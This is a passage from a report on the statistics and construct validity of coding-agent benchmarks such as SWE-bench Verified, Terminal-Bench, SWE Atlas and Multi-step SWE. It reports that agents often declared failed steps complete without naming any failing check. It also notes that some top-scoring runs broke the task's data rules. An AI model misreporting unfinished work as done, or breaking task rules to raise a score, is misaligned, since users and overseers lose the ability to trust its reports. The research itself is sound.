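runs = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)².

With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so 36 runs of both agents take 36,000 attempts.

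These numbers cover only run-to-run variation. Nine runs can establish that one agent leads another by 2 points on the 500 tasks in Verified, but not that the lead would hold on other tasks. The models were fairly weak, averaging between 16% and 64%, and the score of an agent that solves nearly every task has less room to vary.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, repeated one task many times instead. The agent had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The program was scored on hidden flight records by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Three harnesses were each tested with two models, and each of the six combinations made 52 attempts. Their average AUCs differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same combination.

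Small comparisons were therefore unreliable. With three runs of each harness on the same model, the harness with the lower overall average came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The researchers estimated that a reliable comparison would take 39 runs of each harness for the widest gap they saw on one model, and 113 for the widest gap on another. They used a single task, so even that many runs couldn't show which harness is better at other tasks.

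### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt different tasks and each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, the standard error of the gap between the scores is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The gap would have to reach about 5 points to be significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

A paired comparison does better by using the same tasks for both agents and looking only at those where their results differ. If agent A alone solved b tasks and agent B alone solved c, the gap is significant when roughly

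|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c).

Suppose A solves 400 of 500 tasks and B solves 390, with b = 35 and c = 25. A leads by 10 tasks, or 2 points, but would need to lead by 16 to be distinguishable from B. That threshold is about 3 points, down from 5.

Pairing works because the same tasks tend to be hard for different agents, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out. Most of the remaining variation is usually between runs, which makes extra runs more useful. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that pairing lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and that also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. In a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, variation between tasks contributed only about a sixth as much error on SWE-bench Verified as variation between evaluation runs.

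Agents with different strengths need more tasks. Miller gives a formula for planning a paired comparison. With the same 80% chance of detection and K runs of each agent, the number of tasks needed is

n = 7.85 × (D + 2R/K) / Δ²,

where D is the variance, from task to task, of the difference between the two agents' chances of passing. Suppose that difference has a standard deviation of 20 points, so D = 0.04. The median variation in Bjarnason and colleagues' runs corresponds to R = 0.11. Detecting a 2-point lead with nine runs then takes about 1,275 tasks. Even unlimited runs would require 785, so in this example no number of runs on the 500 tasks in Verified would be enough to show that the lead extends to other tasks.

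### Tasks from the same repository

These formulas treat every task as independent, but an agent that knows one repository well, such as Django, will probably do better on many of its tasks. Brand and Denain report that nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, and over 80% come from the five largest repositories.

Statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect,

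1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tasks per repository and ρ is the share of the variance in results that lies between repositories. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ for 129 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found a median of 0.034. Even a ρ this small has a large effect when one project supplies many tasks. If Django supplies 230 of the 500, its design effect is 1 + 229 × 0.034 = 8.8, so those 230 tasks provide about as much evidence about repositories in general as 26 tasks from 26 different projects. Adding more Django tasks could never raise that number above 1/0.034, or about 29.

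For the whole benchmark, m is the number of tasks in a task's repository, averaged over all 500 tasks. If we treat the other 270 tasks as unrelated, m is (230 × 230 + 270 × 1) / 500, or about 106. The design effect is then 4.6, so the 500 tasks give about as much information as 109 independent ones, and the standard error at a score of 80% rises from 1.8 to 3.8 points. The real standard error would be somewhat higher, because the other repositories also contribute clusters.

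The correction matters for judging how an agent would do in other projects, not for its score on these twelve. It probably matters less for a gap between two agents than for a single score, because a paired comparison should cancel much of the effect of task difficulty. When Qiu adjusted for that difficulty, the median ρ fell to 0.012.

Clustering by repository can weaken the evidence for a difference even when the gap is large. In Lewis's experiment with tight limits on context, the better harness led by 17 points. It did better in six repositories and tied in the other five. A test that considers only which harness did better in each repository gives a p-value of 0.0625 after correction for multiple tests, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This test is crude because it ignores the size of each gain, but 11 repositories provide little data for any test.

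Evaluators who run part of a benchmark to save money should therefore spread their tasks over many repositories. Qiu found that 40 tasks from just two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from all of SWE-bench Verified.

### Solving a task once or every time

Repeated runs also reveal how consistent an agent is. The measure used for HumanEval, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Its counterpart, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent passes c of its r runs on a task, the formula is

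pass^k = C(c, k) / C(r, k),

averaged over all tasks. If an agent passes a task on seven of ten runs, only one of the 120 possible sets of three runs consists entirely of failures, while 35 consist entirely of successes. So pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%, and pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%.

The first two agents in this table are invented and have the same pass@1. The other two come from Bjarnason and colleagues.

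| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks and never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has an even chance on every task | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral 2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

For an agent that will work unattended, pass^k is the more relevant score, while pass@k is more useful to someone who can run the agent several times and recognise a good result.

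Recognising a good result can be the hard part. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Once such runs were rejected, keeping the best of three attempts raised the median AUC by 0.0081. In a follow-up experiment, switching to a larger model raised the average by a similar amount, 0.0091. A few attempts can therefore be enough to get a better program, though too few to rank the agents.

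### Neighbouring ranks and saturated tasks

The public results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 cover 26 agents on 89 tasks, with at least five attempts at most tasks. When the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is included, 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring agents in the ranking are too small to distinguish from chance. Only five points separate fifth place from thirteenth. Agents further apart are easier to rank, and about 77% of the 325 pairs differ significantly. Treating every attempt as independent would make the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result.

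SWE-bench Verified has more tasks, but its top agents are just as hard to tell apart. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Coding Agents Have Converged*, 2026) ran paired tests on the top 30 submissions to its public leaderboard, all from 2025 or earlier. None of the 29 pairs of neighbours in the ranking differed significantly, and the median gap was one task. These results can't put the agents in order, but they don't prove that the agents are equally good. On the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

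Part of the problem is saturation, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines as a benchmark's loss of reliable power to separate the top models. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't help to rank them. Across all 134 submissions that Liu and colleagues examined, 468 of the 500 tasks separated at least some of the agents. Far fewer tasks separated the leaders:

| Agents compared | Solved by all | Solved by none | Tasks that separate them |
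|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

Removing the uninformative tasks doesn't make the ranking more certain. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks that separated the top 20, the spread of the top 30 scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but there were still no significant differences between adjacent agents in the ranking. Tasks on which both agents get the same result already have no effect on a paired test. Dropping saturated tasks, as Terminal-Bench did for version 4.0, mainly saves the cost of running them.

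Adding tasks of the same kind is a slow way to tell two agents apart. For a typical pair ranked next to each other near the top, Liu and colleagues estimate that the observed gap would need about 26,000 tasks to become statistically significant. About 900 would be enough if only one of the two agents succeeded on 11% of the tasks, and it was the same agent in 60% of those cases.

When the leading score is close to 100%, a benchmark may have too few unsolved tasks left to show that a new agent is better. The leading score on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is 99.4%, which leaves only about four of its 642 tasks unsolved. A new agent that solved every task would beat the leader on just those four. If two equally good agents disagreed on four tasks, one of them would win all four by chance one time in eight.

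Harder tasks leave more room for improvement, but a benchmark still needs enough tasks to tell agents apart. When Terminal-Bench 3.0 was released, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 34.4%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 33.8%. The benchmark had only 74 tasks, so each score had a standard error of up to 5.5 points, about nine times the gap between the two scores.

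## How much of software engineering do these benchmarks cover?

A benchmark score has construct validity if it measures the ability people take it to measure. Companies often present scores on bug-fixing benchmarks as evidence of general coding ability, but these scores measure only bug fixing. Adding more bug fixes to a benchmark makes its score more precise but doesn't make it measure anything else.

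Berndt and colleagues list five kinds of evidence for construct validity. The weakest is face validity, which only requires a test to look plausible. Repository tasks have it because they come from programmers' real work. The other four require a closer look at the tasks and scores:

| Kind of validity | What it asks | Coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover the main parts of the ability? | A test of "software engineering" should include more than bug fixes |
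| Convergent | Do different measures of the same ability agree? | Two bug-fixing benchmarks should rank the same models in a similar order |
| Discriminant | Do measures of different abilities differ? | A model's refactoring score should not simply follow from its mathematics score |
| Predictive | Does the score predict a result outside the benchmark? | Developers who switch to a higher-scoring model should finish more work |

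### What the benchmarks claim to measure

Berndt and colleagues examined the nine coding benchmarks in the developers' reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three reports. One of the researchers, working with a language model, read the publication that introduced each benchmark and looked for a statement of the ability that the benchmark measures.

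FrontierSWE's announcement had too little information to assess. Of the other eight benchmarks, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual came with an explicit statement of the capability being tested. The researcher had to infer it for the other six. For SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the researcher based the label "software development capability" on a sentence about the complexity of real-world development.

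Seven of the eight benchmarks report a pass rate as a main result, and for most of them it is the only main result. FrontierCode and SWE Atlas also report scores based on rubrics. The eighth, Vibe Code Bench, has agents build web applications and reports the share of user workflows that succeed.

A pass rate is also harder to interpret when a benchmark doesn't record how hard each task is. Berndt and colleagues found only two benchmarks that do. Terminal-Bench estimates how long an expert would take to complete a task, and SWE-Bench Pro marks some tasks as hard.

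The study is preliminary, and Berndt and colleagues don't call any benchmark invalid. They didn't check how the benchmark makers had validated their tests, and another reader might have inferred different labels. But their main argument doesn't depend on the labels. An agent that passes tests for a described change has shown that it can implement changes, but not that it can work out requirements, design a system or review someone else's code.

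### The work inside the tasks

SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of work. Most of its tasks are bug fixes, and the rest are feature requests (9%) and refactoring (4%), according to Brand and Denain. The developers' solutions change an average of five lines for tasks that reviewers expected to take under 15 minutes, 14 lines for tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 lines for tasks of one to four hours.

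The time estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers attempt four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and Brand and Denain don't know how familiar the engineers were with the code.

Benchmarks that claim to test the same kind of work can also differ a lot. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 tasks from two bug-fixing benchmarks and three feature benchmarks. The feature benchmarks define their tasks very differently:

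- FEA-Bench uses changes that add functions or classes, and gives the agent their names and descriptions.
- FeatBench uses changes that only modify existing functions, and gives no such hints.
- FeatureBench removes at least 100 lines of working code and asks the agent to restore the feature.

The researchers measured how widely each reference solution is spread across the project's folders, what share of its changed lines are additions, and how central the affected code is. Central code is complex, changes often or has many connections to other modules. Every pair of benchmarks, including the two bug-fixing ones, differed on at least two of these measures. A gap of only a fifth of a standard deviation counted as a difference, so some of the differences may be small. But all six agents tended to do worse on widely spread changes and central code, so a benchmark's mix of tasks affects its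 scores.

Real requests differ from benchmark instructions too. In most repository benchmarks, the agent gets one complete instruction and no further replies. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, shows that users typically exchange several messages with an agent and are often particular about how it does the work. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that users correct or reject an agent's output 44% of the time, while agents ask for clarification only 1–2% of the time. *RealSWE* (2026) found that rewriting tasks to resemble real requests can substantially change agents' scores.

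### SWE Atlas: questions, tests and refactoring

Some newer suites cover work that issue-based benchmarks leave out. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues) has 284 tasks that engineers wrote for 18 open-source repositories. It comes from Scale AI, which also made SWE-Bench Pro.

In 124 of the tasks, the agent answers a question about a codebase without changing it. One question is how the monitoring tool Grafana prioritizes work when it falls behind on checking alerts. The agent has to run the software and support its answer with what it observes. A model grades the answer against a rubric, and the agent passes only if the answer meets every item.

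Another 90 tasks ask for new tests. The verifier runs the agent's tests on the working code, then replaces the code under test with a version that does nothing. Good tests pass the first time and fail the second. On a task from the document manager paperless-ngx, the function that processes incoming mail was replaced with one that always returns 0. GPT-5.4 had tested it on messages that needed no processing:

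```
self.assertEqual(result, 0)
```

That check passes whether or not the function works. The reference solution's tests used messages that the function should mark as read, move or delete, so they failed when the function did nothing.

The last 70 tasks involve refactoring. The project's tests check that behaviour hasn't changed, and a rubric checks that the agent reorganised the code and removed the old parts. In one comparison, all eight models passed the tests on 60–80% of these tasks, but met the required rubric items 15 to 40 percentage points less often. Tests alone would have missed most of this unfinished work.

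GPT-5.4 in Codex led with 43.5% overall, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with 41.9%. Each succeeded on all three attempts at only 29.2% of the tasks. These models date from spring 2026, so current ones would probably do better. The table gives results for four models in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Questions | Test writing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.0% | 43.3% | 38.6% |
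| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5% | 29.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 30.3% | 10.0% |

The two Gemini models wrote tests about equally well, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than three times as many refactoring tasks as the other. This suggests that the categories measure partly different abilities. An average over all three categories would not show this difference.

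SWE Atlas still gives the agent a single request with no chance to discuss it, and it leaves out infrastructure, networking and most security work.

### Multi-step SWE: living with earlier decisions

Most benchmarks discard the agent's code after grading it, so a clumsy design never makes later work harder. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) instead has the agent keep building on its own code. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, 574 in all, and a time limit of two to four hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it release by release to version 5.5.

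The tasks cover speeding up code, adding features, following new versions of a standard and moving old applications to newer frameworks. Each step of a task has its own verifier, built where possible from an existing standard, an official test suite or the recorded behaviour of the original program. The agent solves the task only if it passes every step.

The table gives the percentage of runs that solved the whole task, by type of work, and the percentage of individual steps passed. Each model made four attempts per task.

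| Model | All tasks | Speed | Features | New versions | Migration | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5 | 34.7 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 19.2 | 56.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8 | 45.8 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 17.3 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1 | 16.7 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 15.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 19.2 | 37.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 17.3 | 36.7 |

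Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks went unsolved by all nine models tested. The five models here have similar scores on migration, but their scores on speed span 40 points. This is another reason not to treat "software engineering" as one skill, though there are only 13 migration tasks and the models ran in different harnesses.

The low totals partly reflect the strict scoring. If Opus 5.5 passed each step independently 56.8% of the time, it would complete only about 1% of eight-step tasks. It did much better because successes came in runs. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

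Either errors that carry forward or differences in task difficulty could explain this pattern. To separate the two, researchers would need to start some agents at a later step with the reference solution already in place. Zeng, Liu and Lin leave that experiment for future work, so their results don't yet show how much an agent's earlier code hurts its later performance.

In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no failing check or missing requirement, which is a problem in practice. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. Agents often stopped after passing tests they had written, but those tests repeated the agents' misreading of the specification.

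### SWE-Lancer: paid jobs from one company

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) uses about 1,400 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients paid a total of $1 million. The Decoder reports that the prices range from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. For coding jobs, end-to-end tests operate the finished application as a user would. The test for a bug in profile pictures, for example, logs in, uploads a picture and checks how it appears from another account. In other tasks, the model acts as a manager and chooses between solutions that freelancers proposed.

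Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models OpenAI tested when it introduced the benchmark, completed 26.2% of the coding jobs and made the right choice in 44.9% of the management tasks. On the public part of the benchmark, it "earned" $208,050 out of $500,800. Correct management choices also count towards that total, according to Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer* page, so it shouldn't be read as a freelancer's income.

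In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* reported a score of 81.4% on the public coding jobs. The dataset has changed since 2025, so the two scores may not cover the same tasks, but the improvement is too large for that to explain most of it.

The jobs are varied, but all 463 public tasks come from the repository of one company, Expensify. A high score could therefore partly reflect familiarity with that application.

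### Which work remains untested

Together, these suites cover much more than SWE-bench does, though often with few tasks or few projects.

| Developers' work | Benchmarks that test it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a described bug | SWE-bench and its successors | The instruction is usually clearer than a real request |
| Adding a feature | SWE-Bench Pro, FEA-Bench, ExpertCrowd-SWE | Some instructions give away names or design choices |
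| Explaining code, writing tests, refactoring | SWE Atlas | 284 tasks in total |
| Upgrading and extending software over time | Multi-step SWE | No user feedback between steps |
| Choosing between proposed solutions | SWE-Lancer | Public tasks come from one project |
| Clarifying a request with the user | *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Most other benchmarks leave this out |
| Changing several repositories together | Very few | Most tasks fit inside one repository |
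| Running and monitoring live systems | Very few | Containers rarely reproduce real traffic or failures |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out a gap in benchmarks' coverage of work that spans multiple repositories. It recommends that benchmarks meant to represent work in organisations record how many repositories each task spans and whether the agent needs information from outside the repository it was given.

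### Do different benchmarks agree?

Benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI compared model rankings on more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics. This is reasonable evidence that benchmarks in the same category measure a common ability. But the correlation between benchmarks in different categories was nearly as high, at 0.68, so the results are only weak evidence that coding benchmarks measure an ability specific to coding.

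Both figures are probably higher than they would be for models of similar age, because a 2026 model outscores one from 2023 on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common.

Rankings differ more between benchmarks when the models are similar. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) ranks ten models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Kimi K2 comes fourth on one and eighth on the other. Benchmarks can also put models in the same order but show different gaps between them. In OpenAI's February results, GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2 by 1.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro, 6.8 on SWE-Lancer and 15.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The SWE-Bench Pro result alone would suggest that the two models were nearly equal.

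### Do higher scores lead to more finished work?

People choosing a model most need evidence about whether benchmark scores predict how much a model helps in practice, and there is very little of it. Randomised trials of AI tools have mostly compared working with AI to working without it, so they can't show whether a higher-scoring model helps more.

METR (2026) describes two such trials. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, ten developers from the first group took 18% less time with AI and 47 new developers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The shift from slower to faster work is in the direction one would expect from rising benchmark scores.

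However, METR considers the new estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the work where AI helped most. The tools and projects had also changed, not only the models.

A US export control directive happened to allow a more direct test. It cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days starting on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked the public GitHub pull requests of 297 developers who had been using Fable 5. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

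Hua compared the Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change from the Fable 5 users' change, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Hua also studied developers before and after ordinary model upgrades.

| Comparison | Outcome | Change with the higher-scoring model | 95% interval |
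|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 available or suspended | Pull requests merged within a week | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Five upgrades | Pull requests merged within a week | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Five upgrades | Pull requests with a failed automatic check | +0.3 points | −1.4 to +2.0 |
| Six upgrades | Merged pull requests per developer per week | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but the paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. Before Fable 5's release, its future users were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests within a week. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 failed about a third fewer tasks than Opus 4.8. If it had also cut the number of unmerged pull requests by a third, the merge rate would have risen by only about 2.5 points, which is well inside the first interval.

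The upgrade results are more precise. About 95% of pull requests were merged before the upgrade, so cutting the unmerged share by a third would have added about 1.7 points, which is outside the interval. But developers chose when to switch, and good code can go unmerged because plans changed.

Merging is also a weak measure of quality here. Authors merged 95% of a sample of 2,019 pull requests themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A better model might also save a developer an hour of corrections without affecting whether the change is merged. The weekly count could reflect some of that saved time, but its interval still includes gains of up to 10%.

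Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly hand over work the older model could already do, so extra ability on hard benchmark tasks goes unused. This fits the high merge rates, although the study doesn't test it directly.

So there is no good evidence yet that a lead of several points on a repository benchmark means more finished work. Hua's study is the first to test this with the same developers, and there seems to be no comparable study of how much work the code takes to maintain afterwards. The closest to positive evidence is METR's maintainer review, in which acceptance rates rose with test scores, but more slowly.

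### The case for narrow benchmarks

A benchmark can be useful without covering all of software engineering. Brand and Denain argue that near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects unaided. Even that limited ability would be valuable, because engineers could spend more time on design and new features. Contamination and faulty tests have since weakened the evidence from Verified, but the argument applies to any well-made test of one skill.

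Narrow tests are also easier to repeat. The same patch should get the same result each time it is run against stable tests in a fixed container, whereas broader suites often need a model to judge the work. Raghavendra and colleagues advise comparing SWE Atlas scores only if they come from the same version of the judge. A broad benchmark may therefore measure more of the job but be worse for tracking change over several years.

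A model's score on a narrow benchmark can also indicate how well it does at other tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed results from 39 benchmarks and found that one factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. SWE-bench Verified contributes to that factor, alongside tests of science and mathematics. A second, much weaker factor separates models that are good at agent tasks from those that are better at vision and mathematics, and Claude models score highest on it.

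How much this supports narrow benchmarks depends on why the scores move together. If one general ability drives them, a model that improves at fixing bugs should also improve at work the benchmarks don't test. But companies may be training models separately for each kind of task that customers want or benchmarks measure. In that case, progress on bug fixes implies little about work that nobody has trained for. Epoch AI's analysis can't distinguish between these explanations because both predict similar benchmark scores.

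Even when used only to rank models, a narrow benchmark works best if the models differ widely in ability. Liu and colleagues could not rank the leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. Testing a skill is also a poor way to choose between leading models when nearly every one of them has mastered it.
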